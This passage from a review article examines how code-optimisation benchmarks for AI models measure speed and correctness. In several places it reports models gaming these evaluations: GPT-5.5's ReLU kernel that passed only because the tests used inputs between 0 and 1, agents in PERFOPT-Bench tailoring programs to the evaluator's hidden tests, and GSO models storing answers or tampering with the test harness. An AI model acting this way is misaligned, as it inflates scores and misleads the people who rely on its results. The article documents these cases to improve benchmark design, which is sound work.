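Even among the 209 tasks that the researchers checked by hand, the new tests confirmed fewer than half of the improvements (45 and 49 per cent). Some of the rest may not be improvements in practice, but the framework also has faults. In one task, it generated tests for a helper function that exists only in the baseline program. Those tests passed validation, which uses the baseline, but could not run on the faster solution.

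### Inputs that favour one program

The framework shows the model the code under test and instructs it to write inputs that "make inefficient code run longer". This is a good way to detect an improvement, but it can exaggerate the improvement if the new program is slow on other inputs.

Sorting is a simple example. Insertion sort takes the numbers in order and moves each one back to its place among those before it. Quicksort picks one number, separates the smaller numbers from the larger ones, and then sorts each part in the same way. A simple version always picks the first number. For a list of 1,000 different numbers, the two methods need this many comparisons:

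| List | Insertion sort | Simple quicksort |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | about 250,000 | about 11,000 |
| Already sorted | 999 | 499,500 |

Replacing insertion sort with quicksort cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of about 23 on shuffled lists but multiplies it by 500 on sorted ones. An evaluator who looked only for inputs that slow down the baseline would miss the sorted list. A fair set of performance tests also needs inputs that slow down the new program.

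### The effect on the models' results

Le and colleagues also ran the new tests on programs written by three models. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 1,538, on which each model's program was significantly faster than the baseline.

| Model | Benchmarks' tests | Tests by DeepSeek-V3.1 | Tests by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 680 | 698 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 396 | 402 |
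| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80 | 274 | 262 |

On the original tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to improve on the baseline in one task out of ten. On the new tests, it does so in almost half. The ranking of the models stays the same, but the gap between first and last place grows from 70 tasks to more than 400, so the weak original tests had mainly understated how much better Claude was.

For EvalPerf alone, the order does change. Gemini leads Claude by 15 tasks to 12 on the original tests, but Claude leads by 52 to 48 on DeepSeek's tests and by 48 to 45 on GPT-4o's. These differences are too small to show which model is better on EvalPerf's 118 tasks. If wrong programs again count as not significant, as they did for the reference solutions, the counts also depend on correctness, and part of Claude's lead could come from writing more correct programs.

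PIE may have a similar weakness. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025), which presents another generator of performance tests, points out that PIE measured its speedups on correctness tests. PIE's simulator removes timing noise, but it can't reveal an improvement that doesn't change the running time on the chosen inputs. PIE would therefore underestimate the speedup from a model whose edits help mainly on large inputs.

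### Programs that write the inputs

An input large enough to slow a program down is often too long for a language model to write out. A list of a million numbers would exceed many models' limits, and a model is likely to make mistakes even in a long list that fits. Test designers therefore have the model write a short program that produces the input.

To build EvalPerf's inputs, Liu and colleagues showed a model a correct solution and had it work out the input format, the growth rate and the kind of input that would take longest. The model then wrote a function that takes a number called the scale and returns an input, which gets harder as the scale increases. For a program that tests whether a number is prime by trying possible divisors in turn, the function searches for a large prime. Large random numbers would be a poor choice because the program stops at the first divisor it finds, and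 77 per cent of whole numbers are divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

Liu and colleagues drew 16 of these functions per task and doubled the scale repeatedly until a correct solution needed more than 20 seconds or 16 gigabytes of memory. They then ran the solutions they had collected from 21 models. They kept a task only if every solution executed more than 10,000 instructions, about as many as it takes to print "hello world", and the solutions formed at least four groups of clearly different speed.

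Of EvalPerf's 563 initial tasks, 121 remained. Neighbouring groups of solutions have to differ by at least 20 per cent, so with four groups the slowest solution executes at least 1.95 times as many instructions as the fastest (1/0.8³). EvalPerf's inputs therefore reveal differences between programs. But almost four fifths of the tasks were dropped, which shows that larger inputs can't make every correctness benchmark suitable for measuring speed, since many simple tasks leave little room for one solution to be faster than another.

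One weakness of this procedure is that the slowest solution limits the inputs for all the others. Suppose the task is to compute the nth Fibonacci number, the scale is n, and one of the collected solutions is the textbook recursive program. At n = 32 that program makes about 7 million calls, which takes about a second. At n = 64 it would make 34 trillion and run for more than a month at 10 million calls per second. The inputs would therefore stop at n = 32, where a simple loop takes only 32 steps and a better method would be hardly any faster. The filter would probably remove such a task for needing too few instructions.

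The generator also depends on the solution it is shown. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* tried EvalPerf's method on its own data, which had no standard solution for each task, so the researchers had to run the method once with the slowest solution and once with a random one.

### Levels of difficulty

ENAMEL's levels avoid the problem of the slowest solution, because slow programs drop out early and larger inputs separate the rest. In the Fibonacci task, the recursive program should drop out at the first of the three scored levels. The second level, with n up to 9,000, and the third, with n up to 10,000, separate the loop from methods whose number of steps is proportional to the logarithm of n, and then those methods from one another.

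Only the slowest of a level's four tests counts towards the score, so the choice of inputs is particularly important. Qiu and colleagues had ChatGPT draft a test generator for each task, and a human expert added the difficult cases the draft had missed. They found that the GPT-written generators behind EffiBench and Mercury produced mostly random inputs.

Random inputs can make a slow method look fast. A simple way to find a short string inside a longer one is to compare them character by character at every position. With random letters, the first comparison at each position usually fails, so searching a million characters takes little more than a million comparisons. If the long string is a million a's and the short one is 999 a's followed by a b, every position requires a thousand comparisons, and the total is about a billion.

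Qiu and colleagues measured this effect with the prime-number task. A correct but slow program had an efficiency score of 0.91 on random inputs, close to the expert solution's 1.0, but scored 0.17 on the expert's inputs.

The expert's work makes ENAMEL expensive to extend, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't guarantee hard inputs for every program, because a model may use a method whose worst case the expert did not consider.

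### COFFE's stress tests

Peng and colleagues tried to automate more of this work for COFFE. Their method first adds "contracts" to a correct solution, which stop the program if an input breaks the rules of the task, for example if a length is negative or three numbers can't be the sides of a right-angled triangle. A language model then writes large tests as short expressions or generator functions. If a test violates a contract, the model can correct it. When a contract causes many such conflicts, another model call decides whether the test or the contract is wrong.

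Peng and colleagues report that about 99 per cent of the resulting tests are correct and that together they run 96 per cent of the lines of code. Neither figure is much evidence that the tests reveal differences in speed. In the triple-sum task, for example, the lists 1, 2, 3 and 1, −1, 0 are valid and together run every line of the baseline program, but they couldn't distinguish a fast method from a slow one.

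A more relevant measure is how much the computation required varies between solutions to the same task. Peng and colleagues measured this for programs by Llama 3.1, using the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. For single functions, the spread was 19.05 per cent on the original tests and 27.26 per cent on COFFE's. If half of the solutions required one amount of computation and half another, the slower half would require 1.47 times as much as the faster half on the original tests and 1.75 times as much on COFFE's. For complete programs, the spread rose only from 15.73 to 17.60 per cent. These gains are modest compared with the 333-fold difference that a list of 1,000 numbers can produce in the triple-sum task.

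Le and colleagues obtained a far worse result when they applied COFFE's method to their 1,345 tasks. The reference solution was significantly faster on 27 tasks (2.0 per cent) when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the tests, and on 6 (0.4 per cent) when GPT-4o wrote them. With their own method, the shares had been 24 and 25 per cent respectively.

These figures are too low for weak inputs to be the whole explanation. If every comparison had been valid and the programs had been equally fast, chance would have produced about 67 significant results. Either many comparisons failed, or many of the "faster" solutions were slower on these inputs. Le and colleagues were also testing a competing method against their own. The re-evaluation is a reason to check COFFE's tests before relying on them, but it doesn't show how well the tests separate programs by speed when the tests run properly.

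### One edit at several input sizes

Even a well-chosen input gives the speedup at only one size, and speedup can vary greatly with size. The SWE-Opt task on xarray is based on pull request 7578, a proposed change to the project. When Sarıkayak and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6's edit for this task on inputs of increasing size, its speedup grew to about 100, while its peak memory reduction stayed near 16.

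Time and memory can behave differently even if both grow in proportion to the input. Suppose every call has a fixed overhead of 1 millisecond. Each thousand items then adds 1 millisecond and 16 MB for the baseline program, and 0.01 milliseconds and 1 MB for the edited program.

| Items | Baseline time | New time | Speedup | Memory reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 ms | 1.01 ms | 2.0 | 16 |
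| 10,000 | 11 ms | 1.1 ms | 10 | 16 |
| 100,000 | 101 ms | 2 ms | 50.5 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,001 ms | 11 ms | 91 | 16 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,001 ms | 101 ms | 99 | 16 |

The fixed overhead hides most of the speedup on small inputs. Memory has no such overhead in this example, and SWE-Opt subtracts the memory in use before the call, which may be why the memory reduction in the xarray task was so steady. The average speedup over the five rows is 50, but it would be 21 without the two largest inputs. A benchmark's designers can therefore more than double an average speedup just by adding larger inputs.

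Measuring several sizes also helps explain an improvement. In this example the speedup levels off just below 100, because both programs have the same growth rate. If the edit had replaced an O(n²) method with an O(n) one, the speedup would eventually grow tenfold with every tenfold increase in input size. A single measured speedup of 50 would fit either case, although the two edits would perform very differently on an input a hundred times as large.

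Larger inputs make differences in speed easier to see, but they don't show how often users would benefit. Somebody who only checks lists of six numbers gains nothing from the faster triple-sum program. If the designers know which input sizes are common in real use, the main score should reflect those sizes, and results for larger inputs should be reported separately. Otherwise, a plot of speedup against input size lets readers look up the sizes they need, including any small inputs on which the new program is slower.

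## Do the tests catch fast programs that are wrong?

A program can run faster by skipping work, sometimes including work it needs to do to be correct. If the tests miss the error, a benchmark that scores only correctness counts the program as an ordinary pass, but one that also scores speed can rank it above a correct program. Selecting the fastest outputs therefore favours errors that the tests miss.

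*KernelBench-Verified* documents an extreme case. In one KernelBench task, the program has to apply ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all others unchanged. Every test input was between 0 and 1, so returning the input unchanged gave the right answer. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that did this whenever the input was the same size as the test's, and its measured speedup was 374x.

### How missed errors inflate the scores

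Suppose a model produces 100 outputs. Sixty are correct, with a mean speedup of 1.5, and 40 are wrong, with a mean speedup of 5. If the tests miss a tenth of the wrong ones, 64 outputs pass, and their mean speedup is (60 × 1.5 + 4 × 5)/64 = 1.72.

| Wrong outputs missed | Pass rate | Mean speedup of passing outputs | Average with a fallback score of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 1.50 | 1.30 |
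| 5% | 62% | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| 10% | 64% | 1.72 | 1.46 |
| 25% | 70% | 2.00 | 1.70 |

Even tests that catch 90 per cent of wrong programs overstate the average gain by half here (0.46 instead of 0.30). This happens because the wrong programs are fast. If their mean speedup were 1.0, the passing outputs would have a mean speedup of 1.47, which is slightly too low.

Best-of-k scoring makes the problem worse. In the 10 per cent row, 4 outputs in 100 are wrong but pass. If every wrong output is faster than every correct one, a wrong program wins whenever at least one of the k outputs is wrong but passes. For independent outputs, the probability of this is 1 − 0.96ᵏ, which is 28 per cent for k = 8 and 80 per cent for k = 40. Timing the winner again corrects for lucky measurements, but a wrong program that really is faster still wins.

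### Coverage and mutation score

Programmers measure how thorough a set of tests is in several ways. Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes, such as the true and false sides of an "if", that the tests reach. To calculate the mutation score, the evaluator makes copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small error planted in it. The score is the share of mutants for which at least one test gives a different result than it gives for the original program. It excludes mutants that behave exactly like the original.

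Take a function that returns the absolute value of a whole number x by flipping its sign if x < 0. A single test with x = −3 executes every line but only one side of the decision, so line coverage is 100 per cent and branch coverage 50 per cent. Adding x = 3 raises branch coverage to 100 per cent. Three possible mutants change the condition:

| Condition in the mutant | Effect | Do the tests −3 and 3 detect it? |
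|---|---|---|
| x > 0 | Wrong for every number except 0 | Yes |
| x < −1 | Wrong only for −1 | No |
| x < 1 | None, since flipping the sign of 0 gives 0 | Left out |

The mutation score is therefore 1/2, despite full line and branch coverage. A test with x = −1 would raise it to 1.

Full coverage would not have exposed the ReLU shortcut, because the line that returned the input ran in every test. Coverage also depends on which program the evaluator measures. An optimised program often handles certain inputs with special code that the baseline lacks, so tests that execute every line of the baseline may never run that code.

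A few simple tests can miss many errors, as they did in HumanEval. In 2023, the EvalPlus project added tests to this benchmark. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that some programs that had passed the original tests were wrong, and that the extra tests changed the ranking of the models. Adding tests can never raise a pass rate, but the ranking changed because some models' rates fell more than others.

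In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) measured how well coverage and mutation score guide the search for mistakes in programs that models wrote. Five models wrote 233,300 Python programs, of which 73,785 behaved differently from the reference programs. The researchers kept only faults that fewer than 25 per cent of the available tests exposed, and at most one per task for each model, which left 6,066. For each fault and each measure, they drew tests at random from a pool written by a language model and kept those that raised the score, until the selected tests scored as high as the whole pool. They repeated this 100 times.

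The first column of figures below shows the average over the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The second shows the average recalculated from the published rates, with equal weight for every fault.

| Tests chosen to maximise | Faults exposed, average of combinations | Faults exposed, all faults equal |
|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | 32.9% | 37% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | 44% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% | 40% |

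Even tests with the highest scores achievable from the pool missed more than half of these faults. According to the abstract, mutation testing performs slightly better, but branch coverage does best on both averages.

The rates are low partly because the researchers chose hard faults. About a third of the tests exposed the median fault among all 73,785, so ten random tests would catch such a fault 98 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent of tests expose a fault, ten random tests would have just a 10 per cent chance of catching it. When a model revises its program until the visible tests pass, the faults that remain are the ones few tests expose.

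A test can also expose a fault but fail to flag it because its expected answer is wrong. The tests in the study flagged only 1 to 2 per cent of the faults, mainly because the language model had written incorrect expected answers. When evaluating edits, researchers can avoid most of this problem by running the baseline program to get the expected answers, as Ye and colleagues do in anchor verification.

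### What KernelBench's check misses

KernelBench compares a program's output with PyTorch's on five random inputs of a fixed size. Du and colleagues used mutation analysis to measure how much this check misses. They planted 10,303 errors in correct programs for 188 of the benchmark's problems and kept the 7,384 that they could expose with a valid input. KernelBench's check missed 1,248 of these, or 16.9 per cent.

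| Kind of error | Example | Planted errors | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Adding instead of subtracting | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Reading along the wrong axis | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | Breaking ties wrongly | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Skipping the last few elements | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | Not waiting for other threads | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision | Using 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers | 271 | 78.6% |

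The kinds of error that the check misses most often include several that save time, such as dropping a wait or using less precise numbers. At a miss rate of 16.9 per cent, the model in the opening example would appear to have a pass rate of 67 per cent and a speedup of 1.85. Planted errors may not resemble the ones a model makes, though. In a small test of this, Du and colleagues had a model write optimised programs for 60 problems. Three were wrong. One of these didn't compile, and the other two had kinds of error that are in the table.

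Some of KernelBench's flaws are in the tasks themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged about 40 of the 250 problematic, for reasons such as a slow baseline or an output that barely changes with the input. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran their own optimisation system on the 200 easier tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13. Without the flawed tasks, the average was 1.49. Slow baselines may explain part of this drop, so it doesn't measure the effect of wrong programs alone.

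The replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each program with several input configurations and starting states. Unlike KernelBench, it also covers the backward pass, the calculation used to train a neural network.

Correctness tests can't fix a task that has the same answer for every input. *KernelBench-Verified* identifies three KernelBench problems whose operations always produce zero, so GPT-5.5 wrote programs that just return zeros, with speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x. These programs are correct, but their speedups don't measure the ability to write fast code, so the new benchmark excludes the three problems.

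### Rounding and tolerance

Computers round the results of calculations with fractional numbers, so the order of a sum can change its result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Fast programs often add numbers in a different order from the baseline, and a test that demanded identical results would reject many correct ones. Evaluators therefore accept an output if

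|new − reference| ≤ a + r × |reference|

where a is the absolute tolerance and r the relative one.

In the check that Du and colleagues audited, both tolerances are 0.01. One task applies softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The list has 393,216 entries, so the average share is about 0.0000025. A program that outputs only zeros passes because every correct value is within 0.01 of zero.

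A stricter tolerance has its own drawbacks. When *KernelBench-Verified* lowered it from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's pass rate on the simplest tasks fell from 99 to 83 per cent, while its speedup among correct programs rose from 0.90 to 1.25, even though the programs hadn't changed. The stricter rule rejected programs that add up very long lists, where rounding errors are largest. These tended to be slow, so excluding their tasks raised the average speedup, which is another example of the selection effect.

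*HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) ties the tolerance to the calculation. For a sum of ℓ terms, the absolute tolerance is at least

ε × √ℓ × (largest value in the reference output)

where ε is the relative spacing of numbers at the precision used, about 0.00000012 for 32 bits. The square root is there because independent rounding errors partly cancel. For the softmax task, this comes to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, far too little to let zeros pass. But the rule only sets a minimum, so a large fixed tolerance would still let them through.

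On two of KernelBench's largest problems, no tolerance of this kind can meaningfully test whether a program is correct. Du and colleagues compared the official 32-bit reference with the same calculation in 64 bits and found that the reference's own error exceeds the benchmark's tolerance.

Some properties can be checked without a tolerance. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) proposes checking that a program handles infinite and undefined values properly, gives the same result on every run, and works for inputs of different sizes. The paper attributes KernelBench's weakness mainly to what its check tests and secondarily to the tolerance.

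### Hidden inputs and random comparison

If a model knows the test inputs, it can fit its program to them, so *KernelBench-Verified* adds hidden ones. It multiplies the original inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and a program has to pass on both the original and the multiplied inputs. Negative inputs expose the ReLU shortcut. However, most of the fall in GPT-5.5's overall speedup, from 1.43 to 0.88, came from switching on a faster mode in the PyTorch baseline, and the negative inputs had little to do with it.

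By the mutation measure, the hidden inputs increased the detection rate for planted errors by 4.0 percentage points, and a stricter tolerance added another 4.5. Du and colleagues point out that multiplying the inputs doesn't change their size, so it can't reveal a program that skips the last few elements only when the length isn't a round number.

*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) shows that whether a test catches an error can depend on the input size. Sarkar planted typical transcription errors in correct programs and tested them at many sizes. One faulty softmax program passed all 10 tests at regular sizes, such as 256, but failed 6 of 10 at awkward ones, such as 3.

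Harsher inputs can also make a test reject correct programs. Du and colleagues reconstructed Sarkar's method from his paper and counted 107 false rejections. These occurred because inputs that mix very large positive and negative numbers magnify rounding errors. Sarkar reports no false rejections among his 15 correct programs, for which he set separate tolerances, so the reconstruction may partly explain the 107. Choosing inputs carefully improves error detection more than adding inputs does. Two inputs per problem, selected for the planted errors they expose, detected 98.0 per cent of those errors, against 83.1 per cent for the five official inputs. When some errors were left out of the selection process, two inputs detected 94.8 per cent of them.

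Hidden inputs stay hidden only if agents can't learn them from repeated feedback. *HPCAgent-Bench* generates inputs from two secret seeds (starting values for a random number generator). One seed generates the tests an agent can use while it works, and the other generates the tests for the final grade. Both sets of tests vary the inputs' sizes as well as their values, within a range declared for each task.

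Random inputs are easy to use when a baseline program can supply the expected answers. Lu and colleagues compare the optimised program's outputs with the baseline's on nine input configurations per task. A small number of tests can miss frequent failures. A program that fails on a tenth of inputs passes five random tests 59 per cent of the time, and five passes rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above 45 per cent. Ruling out rates above 1 per cent takes about 300 passes, and the result applies only to inputs like those tested. The ReLU shortcut, for example, would have passed any number of tests on inputs between 0 and 1. The comparison also treats the baseline's bugs as correct, so it would penalise an edit that fixed one.

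Comparing outputs also misses damage elsewhere, such as when a program writes outside the memory meant for its results. *RESOLVE* (2026), which combines testing with proof, therefore compares a fingerprint of all memory after each run.

### The PERFOPT-Bench audit

Hidden tests did not stop agents from fitting their programs to the evaluation in PERFOPT-Bench. Cui and colleagues built the benchmark from C programs that work but are deliberately slow. A language model proposed more than 180 task categories, and an automated process made the tasks harder until a trial agent solved about 45 per cent of them. An expert then chose 12 of the remaining 28 or so. The agents received a description, the code and a test script, but not the reference solution, the hidden tests or their inputs. A speedup counts only if the program passes the hidden tests.

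After the first round, a few of the seven agent stacks had speedups far above the rest. The original figures that the paper reports range from 108 to 493, while no verified result exceeds 23.5. The researchers read the agents' logs and found that some agents had studied how the evaluator tested the program and tailored their code to those tests. In one representative case, the agent changed only the program, not the final test code.

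The paper lists seven shortcuts among the 84 combinations of stack and task, six by stacks using GPT-5.5 and one by a stack using Kimi K2.6. Cui and colleagues discarded one result and re-evaluated the other six tasks under stricter instructions, which gave speedups between 1.0 and 13.1. Without the audit, the leaderboard would have been badly wrong, because replacing a single speedup of 10 with 493 raises a geometric mean over 12 tasks by 38 per cent.

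Seven is probably a minimum, because the audit started from extreme speedups. A shortcut that made a program 12 times as fast would have looked like an ordinary success. A single expert reviewed the suspicious cases. Also auditing a random sample of unremarkable results would show how many shortcuts this approach misses.

### Specialisation or exploitation?

Fitting a program to its workload is often good engineering. In profile-guided optimisation, for example, a developer records how a program behaves in normal use and tunes it for that pattern. If a company only processes images 1,024 pixels wide, code written for that width is a real improvement, whereas a stored table of answers for the benchmark's own images is not. Cui and colleagues propose that a method should stay effective when equivalent inputs replace the test inputs, though the result depends heavily on which inputs count as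 equivalent. They acknowledge that the boundary between legitimate tuning and exploiting the benchmark has to be drawn case by case.

Designers of GPU benchmarks disagree about whether a program must work at input sizes other than the one tested. *KernelBench-Verified* deliberately keeps sizes fixed, because a compiler can produce faster code when it knows them. One of its example programs has a loop written for exactly 64 channels. The program is 2.2 times as fast as the baseline but would silently ignore any further channels. Sarkar would count a program that fails at other sizes as wrong. Both positions are reasonable for different users, and a program can satisfy both by checking the size first and running general code if it isn't the expected one.

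A benchmark can settle much of the dispute by specifying in advance which inputs a program must handle, as *HPCAgent-Bench* does for input sizes. A program that gives a wrong answer within that range then fails, however fast it is. Timing the program on new inputs from the same range would also reveal whether it is correct throughout but fast only on the inputs its author expected. *KernelBench-Verified*, however, uses its hidden inputs only to check correctness and measures speed on the original inputs.

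### Proving that two programs are equivalent

An equivalence checker tries to prove that two programs agree on every input, or to find an input on which they differ. This is useful for catching rare errors. If an edit is wrong for a single value of a 32-bit input, a million random tests will miss the error 99.98 per cent of the time, while a checker can analyse all 4.3 billion values at once.

*CIRBench*, which Yang, Ding and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, evaluates language models on 800 tasks involving LLVM IR, an intermediate form into which many compilers translate programs before producing processor instructions. It combines a check that the code is valid with equivalence checking and timing. The six models tested did worse than the compiler at the median, but the best single result was 4.96 times as fast as code compiled at the aggressive O3 setting.

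Compiler developers commonly use a checker called Alive2 for LLVM IR. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026) says they rely on it because manual tests miss subtle errors. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) describes how Alive2 checks that the new code gives the same result as the old code for every input on which the old code is defined, and that it adds no undefined behaviour (operations whose result the language leaves open).

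*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) describes the limits of the proof. Alive2 can run out of time on long or complicated code, and it validated only 20 of 30 loop-free transformations with fixed number sizes. It also checks loops only up to a set number of repetitions, so it could miss the error in the edit that replaces a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to N with N(N+1)/2. With a limit of 100 repetitions, a checker would confirm that the two programs agree up to N = 100 but never reach N = 46,341, where the 32-bit formula overflows. Exact equivalence is also too strict for programs that reorder sums of fractional numbers, so it suits integer code better than most GPU programs.

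### Reading the code

A reviewer can notice a shortcut that no test input exposes. *KernelBench-Verified* had two language models review the 453 programs that passed its hidden tests and beat the faster baseline. Both models flagged the same six. Human reviewers judged four of these to be real shortcuts and two to be legitimate specialisation.

One of the four multiplied each prediction by the wrong target value. It passed because the task's output was a single average over about a billion random entries, and the error hardly changed that average.

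The count of four is probably too low. One reviewer flagged eight more programs, which the paper describes as containing incorrect algebra whose results happened to fall within the tolerance. These may not be deliberate shortcuts, but the programs are still wrong and have recorded speedups.

Lange and colleagues tested specialised model reviewers on small sets of programs, half of them correct and half wrong, and the reviewers classified between 73 and 82 per cent correctly. In practice, wrong programs would be a much smaller share of those that have already passed the tests. If 5 per cent were wrong and a reviewer judged 80 per cent of each kind correctly, it would flag 4 wrong programs and 19 correct ones in every 100. Only about one in six flagged programs would be wrong, so a person would still have to check each one.

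## What do benchmarks on real software find?

In a repository benchmark, each task is based on a change that a developer made to speed up an open-source project. The model receives the project as it was just before that change and has to make it faster. The table compares four such benchmarks.

| | SWE-Perf (2025) | GSO (2025) | SWE-fficiency (2025) | SWE-Opt (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 140 | 102 | 498 | 102 |
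| Source | Nine Python projects | Ten projects, about 60% of tasks not purely Python | Nine Python projects | pandas, scikit-learn, xarray |
| Correctness check | The same unit tests that measure speed | Outputs must match the original's | The project's tests of the changed code | Relevant tests, ten in the median task |
| Workloads | About eight unit tests per task | One visible script and several hidden ones | One visible script | 2 to 24 configurations |
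| What the model is told | Which functions to speed up | The visible script | The script | A description and the function to speed up |
| Score | Average time saved | Share of tasks that match the expert | Harmonic mean of model's speedup / expert's speedup | Share of tasks with a detectable change, and its size |

The experts in these benchmarks look more reliable than any developer is in practice, because failed attempts at optimisation never become tasks. Sarıkayak and colleagues, for example, chose changes that the projects' maintainers had labelled as performance improvements, and 93.1 per cent of them had a detectable effect on running time. Nearly every task therefore has room for improvement, but a developer handed the same 102 tasks would not necessarily succeed on 93 per cent of them.

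### Unit tests as timers

*SWE-Perf* used unit tests, the short checks that developers run after every change, to measure speed as well as correctness. It searched 102,241 pull requests (proposed changes) from 12 popular Python projects for tests that seemed to take over 30 per cent less time after the change. A stricter round with 20 repetitions left 140 tasks.

The score is a cautious estimate of the time saved, or 0 if the edit is wrong. The evaluator lowers the old running times by 1 per cent, then by 2 per cent, and so on, and applies the Mann-Whitney test each time. The score is the largest reduction at which the new version is still significantly faster. If a test used to take about 1 second and now takes 0.8, the score is a little under 20 per cent, or lower if the timings are noisy.

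By this measure, the experts' changes saved 10.85 per cent on average, far less than the 30 per cent that the first round of selection required. The score is a lower bound, which explains part of the difference. Luck probably explains another part, because the first round used only three runs of each version and so let through some tests with unusually favourable timings.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved the best model result, a saving of 2.26 per cent, which was about a fifth of the experts' saving. It ran in OpenHands, an open-source framework that lets a model explore a project and run commands. Ten models that received the right files and functions but had to write their edit in one go saved between 0.4 and 1.8 per cent. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

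Short tests make large improvements look small. SWE-Perf's tests take 0.28 seconds on average. Suppose a test of that length spends 0.03 seconds in the slow function and the rest on preparation:

| Speedup of the function | Running time of the test | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.265 s | 5.4% |
| 10 | 0.253 s | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.250 s | 10.7% |

An expert who makes a function 1,000 times as fast scores only twice as high as a model that doubles its speed. In SWE-Perf's results, the experts' savings grew with the running time of the test while the models' levelled off, so the gap would probably have been wider on longer tests.

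### Rising scores on GSO

For GSO, Shetty and colleagues had a language model search each project's history for changes that improved speed and write performance tests for those changes. They ran the tests before and after each change, then manually removed tasks with weak tests. They show the agent one test script but score its code on hidden tests with other inputs. In the prompt, they warn the agent not to tune the code to the visible inputs.

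In May 2025, every model matched the expert on fewer than 5 per cent of the tasks. Tasks where the expert had changed code in languages other than Python were especially hard. With ten attempts per task, o4-mini succeeded on 4.0 per cent of them, compared with 21.4 per cent of the tasks where the expert had changed only Python. Giving o4-mini a description of the expert's strategy helped surprisingly little, as its success rate with one attempt was still only 5.7 per cent.

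Scores then rose quickly. According to the winter update from GSO (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25 per cent. Stanford's AIMS Lab has compiled later results from the run reports of Shetty and colleagues. Some outcomes in its table are blank, and the percentages seem to leave those tasks out. For instance, GPT-5.2's 32.18 per cent matches 28 successes in 87 tasks, but no whole number of successes in 102 tasks. The last two columns below are inferred from the percentages in this way.

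| Model | Listed score | Successes / tasks | If blank tasks count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.1% | 45/102 | 44.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high effort | 42.4% | 42/99 | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 40.2% | 41/102 | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.4, highest effort | 34.8% | 32/92 | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.2% | 28/87 | 27.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 27/97 | 26.5% |

The order stays the same, but GPT-5.2's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 shrinks from 4.3 percentage points to 1. Claude Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by four tasks, too few to establish which is better.

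Some of the successes may also be shortcuts. GSO's leaderboard has a separate "Hack-Adjusted" column because top models sometimes store answers or tamper with the program that tests them. The AIMS Lab table doesn't mention this adjustment.

### Beating the expert often but scoring low

SWE-fficiency has the broadest correctness check of the four. On average, 54,000 existing tests exercise the code that the expert changed. Its score, however, can be hard to reconcile with the number of tasks a model does well on. These are three of the 15 models that Ma and colleagues tested:

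| Model | Score | Correct and faster than the expert | Correct and faster than the baseline, but not than the expert | Fails the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.225 | 43% | 47% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 | 52% | 34% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.102 | 47% | 36% | 14% |

Claude 4.5 Opus has the highest score in the study, although the other two models beat the expert more often. This is because the score is a harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to the tasks on which a model falls furthest behind. With every task weighted equally, Claude's score corresponds to 4.4 times the expert's total running time (1/0.225) and GPT-5.2's to 6.8 times.

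Very few tasks could account for this difference. Summed over 498 tasks, it is about 1,150 times the expert's running time on one task. A dozen failures on programs that the expert had made 100 times as fast would be enough to produce it, as would two on programs made at least 1,000 times as fast. Beating the expert by 10 per cent on another fifty tasks would hardly change a model's score. Claude may therefore be the better choice mainly for someone who needs to avoid very slow programs.

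Ma and colleagues also found that over 68 per cent of the experts' speedup came from functions the models never edited, even though the models usually opened the right file. Agents that fell short of the expert tended to stop early, after 30 to 50 of the 100 actions they were allowed. They seem to have accepted the first improvement they found.

The models in the paper date from 2025. A newer model, MiniMax M3, scores 0.348 on the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, according to LLM Stats, a site that collects scores.

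### The same model with better feedback

In *PerfAgent*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to fix both problems without changing the model. Before GPT-5.1 starts work, a profiler interrupts the slow program 100 times a second and records which function is running, including functions in compiled C code. A language model condenses these records into a short summary of where the time goes. After each edit, the system rebuilds the project, runs the tests that the edit could affect, measures the speedup and profiles the new version. GPT-5.1 receives the results and must keep working, up to a limit of five submissions. The system keeps the fastest version that passed the tests.

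Deng and colleagues used GSO and SWE-fficiency-Lite, a random sample of 100 SWE-fficiency tasks, and scored both with GSO's measure, OPT@1. The figures below exclude detected shortcuts.

| Set-up with GPT-5.1 | GSO | SWE-fficiency-Lite |
|---|---|---|
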